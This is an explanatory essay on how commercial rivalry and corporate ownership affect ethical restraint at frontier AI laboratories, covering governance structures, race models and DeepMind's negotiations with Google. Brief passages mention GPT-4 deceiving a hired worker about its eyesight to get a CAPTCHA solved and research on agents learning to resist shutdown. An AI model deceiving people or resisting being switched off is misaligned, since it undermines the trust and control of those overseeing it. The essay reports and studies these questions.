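# Frontier competition and ethical restraint in AI laboratories owned by large companies

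## What is being balanced, and who owns the laboratories

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Several of the laboratories that build them belong to much larger technology businesses. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's holding company. Meta and Microsoft run their own laboratories, and xAI is part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. These owners want their laboratories to match or beat rivals' frontier models, but they have also promised to limit what the laboratories build, release and sell. OpenAI and Anthropic are the natural comparison because they compete in the same market and have made similar promises, but have no parent company.

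In 2026 the two aims conflicted over one contract term. The US Department of Defense asked several AI companies for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything legal, without further limits from the supplier. In February Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Google later signed a contract that gives it no veto over particular uses.

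Ownership alone does not seem to explain the difference between Google and Anthropic. Google has shareholders and a large cloud business to consider, and Anthropic was founded around safety, but OpenAI, which like Anthropic has no parent company, reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

### What the laboratories compete for

Competing at the frontier takes computing power and researchers, and companies that release early gain customers and investment. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and listed computing power, distribution and capital as needs.

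Spending commitments for computing power are now large enough to shape a laboratory's other decisions. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's first public sale of shares, the company must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole filing and put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company with obligations like these needs its revenue to keep growing, because it owes the same amount even if it delays a model or turns away a customer.

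Researchers take knowledge with them when they move between rivals. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), by August 2026 Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was then months behind a June target. Alphabet's shares fell around 5 percent on the day the company announced new leadership for Google DeepMind.

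Customers seem to respond quickly to how a company's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz still found this disappointing, and partly blamed a rough patch when rivals' models compared well with Anthropic's. He also reads the filing as a bet on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that is right, a lead in models compounds, and a company that pauses falls behind by more than the length of the pause.

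### Five forms of restraint

Ethical restraint is a limit a company sets on its own AI work beyond what the law requires. It takes five main forms, and each requires the company to give up something different.

Limits on use rule out certain customers or purposes. Anthropic's two exceptions in the Pentagon dispute are an example, and they lost the company a government customer's business.

A company can also delay a release or withhold it. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and held back the largest version until November. But a delay does not by itself prove restraint. Nolan lists the Gemini 3.5 Pro delay among Google's difficulties and gives no safety reason for it.

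Limits on pace go further because they slow the development of more capable models as well as their sale. Companies rarely offer to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will adopt the rest of a set of proposals called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. The second part is a conditional commitment, meaning a promise of restraint that applies only if rivals accept similar limits, or that lapses if they do not.

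Safety work draws on the same limited money and staff as the race to build more capable AI. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps such a promise.

Disclosure covers safety frameworks and model cards. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and on when the company would hold back. A model card, called a system card in its longer versions, reports a particular model's abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, described a test in which the model falsely claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Publishing these documents gives critics and competitors material, but it also lets outsiders learn whether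 a company has kept its other promises.

### Who owns and controls each laboratory

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Laboratory | Legal form | Who appoints its leader | Who holds the votes | What pays for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's management, under chief executive Sundar Pichai | Alphabet's shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes | Alphabet's income, mostly from advertising |
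| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unit of Meta, a listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Zuckerberg has a majority | Meta's income, mostly from advertising |
| Microsoft AI | Division of Microsoft, a listed company | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella | Microsoft's shareholders, with one vote a share and no controlling owner | Microsoft's income from software and cloud services |
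| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company since June 2026 | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Musk has a majority | SpaceX's other businesses, and investors |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, not listed | The board, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Foundation controls the board; Microsoft and other investors hold large stakes | Investors, and sales of its models |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | The board; a trust elects most directors | The founders' company has 50.1 percent on general matters | Investors, and sales of its models |

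The first four laboratories have no independent board that can overrule the parent. Google DeepMind's chain of command became shorter in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave up the title of chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Nolan, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive.

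On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving to co-found a research company, Discovery Loop. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. He speaks from 27 years at Google, but he also has a new venture to promote. Alphabet is an investor in that venture and will supply its computing power.

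A laboratory with a parent company may still need outside money. In the autumn of 2026, Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund its AI expansion, according to a headline on the site that carried KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's governance. Parent companies and independent laboratories increasingly raise money from the same investors. But a parent company's other businesses can keep earning if the laboratory's models fall behind.

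### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, while none of the four parent companies is. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good.

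The duty is loose because Delaware law, which governs the company, does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and it protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision. Only stockholders above a small ownership threshold can sue over the balance. The company's legal form therefore protects directors who choose restraint but hardly compels them to choose it. Directors of ordinary companies have some of this protection too, since courts seldom second-guess a board's business judgment. Alphabet's directors, for example, could lawfully have turned down the Pentagon's terms.

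Who chooses the directors matters more. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent, but that only the Foundation appoints the board. Those percentages match the split at the reorganization and are probably out of date, because investors put in $110 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. That would shrink an existing holder's share by about an eighth unless the holder bought more.

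The Foundation has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, compared with about $41 million in grants that year. A decision that slowed OpenAI's growth would also leave the Foundation with less money for charity.

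### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, held by people with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it said the purpose was to keep the company's governance in line with its mission. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out the original schedule, under which the Trust would begin by electing one of five directors and gain a second and a third as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

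Anthropic announced that the Trust gained a board majority in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The company had refused the Pentagon's terms about two months earlier, so the Trust's majority does not explain that refusal.

The Trust's majority also did not last in practice. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director as of early October. The Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not named a successor. That left three Trust directors out of six, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust agreement was not public then, and loops could not rule out that a separate unpublished voting agreement restricted the Trust's choices.

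The share sale in November added a rival center of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share of Class F stock, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters and on the directors whom the Trust does not elect. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute this vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the company holding it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, less than 2 percent of Anthropic, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

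It is therefore uncertain how much the Trust could do against the founders' wishes. Its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly through the directors they pick. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the Trust. He thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. In October, its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

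These arrangements shield Anthropic from outside shareholders, who cannot outvote the founders or replace the Trust's directors. They protect it much less if the founders change their minds. In that respect Anthropic is somewhat like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide, although he faces no trust entitled to choose most of the board.

### Large companies without parents

Independent laboratories can now be large companies themselves. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users by February 2026.

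Technology giants also have financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, all in stock without ordinary votes. Amazon also owns notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but it may convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. Google's contract caps its stake at 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon has also invested in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested in both companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own models as well.

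Their leverage comes from contracts. Cloud marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might prioritize their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, over Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic (2026) also announced in May that it would rent chips in the Colossus data centers of SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI.

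As far as the published terms show, none of these contracts gives Google or Amazon a say over which customers Anthropic serves, though some do reward growth. Google committed $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, but $30 billion of it depended on milestones, and Google can tie that money to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

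## Why rivalry and company size could weaken or strengthen restraint

Contracts that reward growth and competition from rivals both give a laboratory reasons to hurry. A company that would prefer to be careful may still take fewer precautions if it expects a less careful competitor to succeed first. Economists and researchers on AI risk have built models to study when this happens and how a company's size and existing business affect it. These models are much simpler than real companies, but they help show what would count as evidence that rivalry or ownership affects restraint.

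### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

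A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, enmity can represent the profits and status that go to the winner.

Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader picks a safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so it must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, because that is the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore overtakes only if

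s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its precautions, s, as far as Δ/e before the follower has any reason to overtake. Since s cannot be more than 1, the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. At that level, the follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If e falls to 0.25 and the lead stays the same, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect. If the two teams are level, neither can take any precautions without falling behind, even if it wants to.

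In this model, more competitors usually make disaster more likely, and so does more information. If e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, have a 75 percent chance of ending in disaster. If all capabilities are public, the chance rises to 83 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival knows it has to skimp on safety. With five teams, the chance is 90 percent when capabilities are unknown and 92 percent when they are public.

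These results rest on strong assumptions: there is a single finish line, only the winner's precautions matter, and teams choose once and cannot make agreements or respond to each other. The benefit of coming first may also be smaller than the model implies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company that enters a market late can learn from the front-runner's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. They also think AI development may be a race to stay ahead that has no finish line.

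### If safety also helps sales

The most important assumption for real companies is that precautions only slow a team down. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list several ways safety can also be profitable. Customers may pay more for a safer product, and a company that avoids accidents also avoids lawsuits, damage to its reputation and burdensome regulation.

A small change to the model covers this case, which Armstrong and his co-authors do not consider. Suppose each unit of precaution takes away a unit of speed, but the extra sales it brings pay for chips and researchers that restore a fraction k of that speed. The score becomes c − (1 − k)s, and by the same reasoning the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(e(1 − k)), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, e = 0.5 and k = 0.5, that level is 0.8 instead of 0.4. If k reaches 1, precautions cause no net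 loss of speed, so the race gives no one a reason to skimp on them.

The size of k probably depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong. A business notices quickly if an AI agent deletes its files, and may switch supplier. It has less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger carry out a cyberattack. Askell and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in preventing harm to third parties, and they doubt that customers can judge how safe a complex model is. They argue that drug companies also gain from speed but avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

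A company's commercial strategy can also affect how much the users of its AI products demand safety, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Customers can even penalize a company for limiting how its products are used. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits from its suppliers, so a company that kept them stood to lose the sale.

### Why an incumbent may hold back and then rush

A large company with a profitable product may have a commercial reason, unrelated to ethics, to delay a new one. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new profits partly replace profits it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect.

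In a hypothetical example, an incumbent earns 100 from its existing product and would earn 120 with a new one, a gain of 20. An entrant that earns nothing now would gain 50 from the new product. The entrant has more reason to invest, even though the incumbent would end up with the larger profit.

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat of entry. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the comparison changes once a rival can bring out the new product instead. Suppose entry would cut the incumbent's profit from 100 to 60 and earn the rival 50. If the incumbent brings out the product first and keeps the rival out, it earns 120. Acting first is therefore worth 60 to the incumbent, which is more than the rival would earn by entering. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the debate, that the incumbent gains more because competition reduces the total profit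 in the market. In this example, the two companies would earn 110 between them, against 120 for the incumbent alone.

The reply depends on Gilbert and Newbery's assumptions that whoever spends most is certain to get a patent and that the patent keeps everyone else out. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the result fails if an entrant that is better at research can sell its patent rights. According to Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, the incumbent again invests less than a challenger when success is uncertain and the invention makes the old product obsolete.

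Frontier AI does not fit the patent story well, because several companies have reached similar capabilities within months of each other. An incumbent could not have kept the others out for long, but it may still hurry to limit its losses. If releasing its own product late would bring its profit from 60 back up to 90, the release is worth 30, compared with 20 before the threat appeared. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) describes how companies with strong positions often resist innovations that threaten them, and how the mere threat of a disruptive entrant can prompt them to act.

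A large company's caution is hard to interpret. Google, for example, kept its chatbots from general release until after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. A company would have waited whether it was protecting its search advertising or worried about safety, and the two motives should lead to different behavior only after a rival has entered the market.

Companies can also wait to learn from someone else's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first. Going first wins market share, which can lead both to release too early. But a release also shows the rival whether a similar system is safe. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the companies stop racing to release first, and each would rather let the other go first. At still higher risk, neither releases immediately,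 which is also what they would choose if they acted together.

### What a parent company adds

The most obvious advantage of having a parent company is its money. In principle, a laboratory with that backing can afford to test its models for longer than one that depends on selling them.

A laboratory may also use its parent company's money to go faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, the extra resources can make development safer, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026),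 the policy school where two of the three authors work. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Nobody knows which side of that number today's frontier laboratories are on, so the model does not settle whether rich parent companies make AI development safer.

Large companies also have more to lose. Askell and her co-authors point out that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if a catastrophe can cost it no more than it is able to pay. A parent with large assets can lose more than a start-up, and a scandal over its chatbot could also hurt the rest of its business. Microsoft, for example, has decades of relationships with corporate customers to protect. But this difference has shrunk now that investors value Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars.

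The demands of the parent's other businesses, however, could weaken restraint. Google puts its laboratory's models into search, phones and office software, so a late model can hold up products that other divisions have already planned. Investors watch for signs that a company is falling behind, which gives executives paid partly in shares a personal reason to avoid delays. If the parent also sells cloud services to a government, a dispute over one AI contract could put that business at risk too. The people who run the cloud business may therefore oppose losing the contract, even if the head of the laboratory might accept it.

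Company size therefore seems likely to help with some forms of restraint and hurt others. Money makes it easier to delay a release or pay for safety research, but it helps much less when an important customer objects to a limit on its use of the product.

### Whether shareholders can force the company's hand

American corporate law generally lets directors of a listed company turn down profitable work, although it is often argued that their duty to shareholders obliges them to take it. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, and showing that another choice would have earned more is not enough.

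*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a 1968 Illinois case, shows how far the protection can go. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs complained that the baseball team lost money because it refused to install lights and play at night. He also alleged that the team's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the neighborhood. The court dismissed the case because it found no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and it noted that the neighborhood's condition could affect the company in the long run.

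The protection has limits. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), Michigan's supreme court made Ford pay a large dividend after Henry Ford had put public benefit ahead of payments to shareholders, but it refused to stop his plan to expand the company's factories. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense at Craigslist, whose directors had openly rejected the aim of increasing the company's value for shareholders.

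Because of its duty to shareholders, a board that turned down military work only because it thought the work wrong might find the decision harder to justify than one that also cited staff resignations, legal risk or the trust of other customers. But an AI company can nearly always cite such reasons, so the duty limits how a board justifies its restraint more than it limits the restraint itself.

Investors can also apply pressure by selling their shares or voting against directors. Votes are a real threat to directors at Microsoft, but much less of one at Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold so much of the voting power. If Meta or Alphabet says its shareholders left it no choice, the explanation is weak, because the founders could have chosen otherwise.

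Askell and her co-authors add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Executives who believe the law requires them to maximize profit may stop looking for alternatives the law in fact allows.

### Holding back together

If every company would prefer a slower, safer race but none wants to slow down alone, the companies have a collective action problem. A company is more likely to hold back if it thinks the others will too. Askell and her co-authors identify four other factors that make cooperation more likely: large gains when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that takes advantage of the others' restraint, and a large loss when nobody cooperates.

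Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company gets 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 1 if both race, 5 if it races while the rival holds back, and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint brings 4p on average and racing brings 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Racing is better however much the company trusts its rival. Now suppose that audits or penalties cut the payoff for racing while the rival holds back from 5 to 3. Racing then brings 2p + 1, and restraint is better whenever p is more than one half. A conditional commitment instead reduces what a company can lose by promising restraint, because the company may drop the promise when rivals race.

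In 2026 several economists tried to estimate how much one company can achieve without such an arrangement. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a forecasting group's scenario, so the comparison between acting alone and acting together is more informative than the exact figures. The model also leaves out companies' revenue from customers during the race.

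Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are somewhat more hopeful about one company acting alone. In their model, a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and all of them can be better off. Both papers consider how rivals respond to one company's restraint, but neither settles whether a real company could make its promise credible when it can rewrite its own policy.

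Companies may also hold back out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause AI development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race when that danger is low. When it is high, the leader no longer gains by racing and pauses to let safety catch up. In between, either outcome can last, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

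Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable internal models. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, in whose model openness increased the danger. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms in the newer one keep watching each other and can respond when a rival speeds up, which makes cheating less attractive. The newer assumption seems closer to the real industry, since companies release new models every few months and see what their rivals release.

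There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when that maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

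The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. This held in all their main analyses. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was less stable and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment also differs from the AI race in that the risk fell only on the player who took it. It gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but provides little evidence about how a company with a board and a safety team would behave.

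The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. It finds only limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

### Predictions for the cases

If rivalry weakens restraint, we should expect companies to loosen their limits soon after a competitor's move, or when their own models have fallen behind. If a company loosens a limit while comfortably ahead, or because new tests show a danger is smaller than it feared, something other than rivalry would have to explain the decision.

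The replacement effect predicts that an established company will be cautious about products that threaten its income, and that much of this caution will disappear within months of a rival's entry. Limits that the company keeps after the rival enters, even though they visibly hurt its business, are better evidence of ethical restraint.

Laboratories owned by large companies will probably find it easier than independent ones to delay a model or pay for safety work, but harder to refuse a customer that also buys other things from the parent company. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is already evidence against a simple version of this prediction.

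Finally, promises to slow down alone are likely to be rare, and most promises to slow down will probably depend on what rivals do. Precautions that customers notice and pay for, such as making a model more reliable, are likely to last longer than those that mainly protect other people.

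## DeepMind's attempts to secure safeguards inside Google, 2014 to 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Before selling it to Google in 2014, they asked for limits on what the company could do with their technology. They then spent years negotiating for a board or a legal structure that could overrule Google, but never got one. After that, Hassabis relied on his own standing inside Google until he gave up running the laboratory in August 2026.

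The fullest account of these negotiations is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis extensively and spoke to his collaborators and critics, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Google has not published the sale agreement or the later proposals, so the history depends largely on participants' memories, especially those of people on DeepMind's side.

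### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) gives the reported price as £400 million (about $650 million at the time). According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta).

As conditions of the deal, Google reportedly agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee the laboratory's work. The founders' willingness to take less money suggests that they cared about more than the price. But the safeguards may not have been the deciding factor, since Google could also offer them a great deal of computing power and freedom to do research.

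The ban on military use was the simpler promise because it ruled out a use in advance. The board would have to judge cases as they came up, so its value depended on who its members were, what information they could see and whether Google had to follow their advice. Neither company has said publicly what powers the board had, and DeepMind declined to name its members.

Both promises were also hard to enforce. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind, the company with the strongest interest in enforcing them. The former shareholders might have been able to sue over a breach, depending on the contract, but they had already been paid. The founders' main remaining leverage was that they and their researchers could leave.

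### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics and safety board met once. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted the meeting in August 2015 at the headquarters of his rocket company, SpaceX.

Those present disagreed about how serious the risks were. Suleyman warned of a public backlash as AI took people's jobs, but Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, thought such fears were overblown, according to the *New York Times* article *Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz et al., 2023). Musk came away convinced that Google would not accept real limits, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023).

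Four months later Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI. Fortune traces OpenAI's founding to Musk's alarm at Google's purchase of DeepMind. Google now had good reason to keep Musk off the board, because a member could use DeepMind's plans to help a competitor. DeepMind had wanted people prominent enough to stand up to Google, but some people that prominent could also fund a rival laboratory.

Musk's conflict of interest explains why he could not stay, but not why the board never met again. Google could have replaced him with someone who had no stake in AI, the kind of person Anthropic later chose for its trust. It did not, which suggests that Google had little wish for an outside board, or that DeepMind's founders had decided to ask for something stronger.

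Meanwhile, DeepMind took some steps that did not require Google to give up any control. In 2016 its researchers worked with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, who helped develop the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, on how to stop AI agents from learning to resist being switched off. In October 2017 the laboratory set up a unit to study AI's effects on society, as *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. These projects could produce useful advice, but they gave nobody the power to stop Google from using a system.

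### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganize under a new holding company, Alphabet, with Google as the largest of several subsidiaries. This made it possible for DeepMind to become a company alongside Google instead of a part of it. The founders' campaign for more independence was code-named Project Mario.

Mallaby describes one DeepMind proposal for a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would need the support of two outsiders to win a disputed vote. Alphabet would still own and fund the laboratory, but it could be outvoted.

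Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015 and Alphabet's in 2019, objected that AI was central to Google's products. The objection was reasonable, since Google already used machine learning in search, translation and advertising and expected to use much more. A board that could outvote Alphabet on DeepMind's research might gain a say over the products that paid for it. DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight because the technology was becoming so important, and Pichai resisted it for much the same reason. As the research improved, both sides' arguments became stronger, which made a compromise less likely.

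The founders also proposed to turn DeepMind into a "Global Interest Company", structured as a company limited by guarantee. British charities and other nonprofits often use this form. Such a company has no shares. Its members each promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and its rules usually prevent it from distributing profits to them. Alphabet would therefore have had no shares in DeepMind to vote or sell, and would presumably have needed contracts to keep its access to the technology.

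A company limited by guarantee would have gone further than the public benefit corporations that OpenAI and Anthropic later became, because it has no shareholders. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation normally elect its directors and can expect a return. A funder can still gain influence over a company limited by guarantee by threatening to withhold money.

Money was the weak point of the plan. Mallaby reports that the founders sought $5 billion in pledges from outside backers so that they could credibly threaten to leave if Google refused. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was to provide $1 billion of it. He too had competing interests, because he had been one of OpenAI's first donors and had joined Microsoft's board in 2017.

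DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, after about £266 million in income from other parts of Alphabet. Without that income, and at the same rate of spending, the $5 billion in pledges would have funded an independent DeepMind for a little over five years. Costs at the frontier then rose greatly, as OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising in 2026 shows. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to sell products or find large investors, as OpenAI did, or stop competing to build the most capable models.

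The threat to leave was also limited because the founders could take people with them but not DeepMind's software and patents, which Google owned. Google could also make staying more attractive. Metz and colleagues report that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google responded by raising pay and stock awards for them and their staff.

### Google ends the talks

Google called off the negotiations in April 2021. Parmy Olson of the *Wall Street Journal* first reported this the following month, citing people familiar with the matter. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes her report. DeepMind's managers had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

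DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a check on Google, but the board they got was made up of Google employees whose careers depended on the company's success. Under the nine-member plan, Alphabet would have held only a third of the seats. A board of insiders can still be useful, since executives who know a product well may notice risks that outsiders would miss.

Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, had already left for a policy job at Google, which he announced in December 2019. By the time the talks ended, DeepMind had also become more dependent on money from its owner, Alphabet, which had waived about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt, according to the 2019 accounts. With losses on that scale, DeepMind had little bargaining power unless another funder was willing to cover them.

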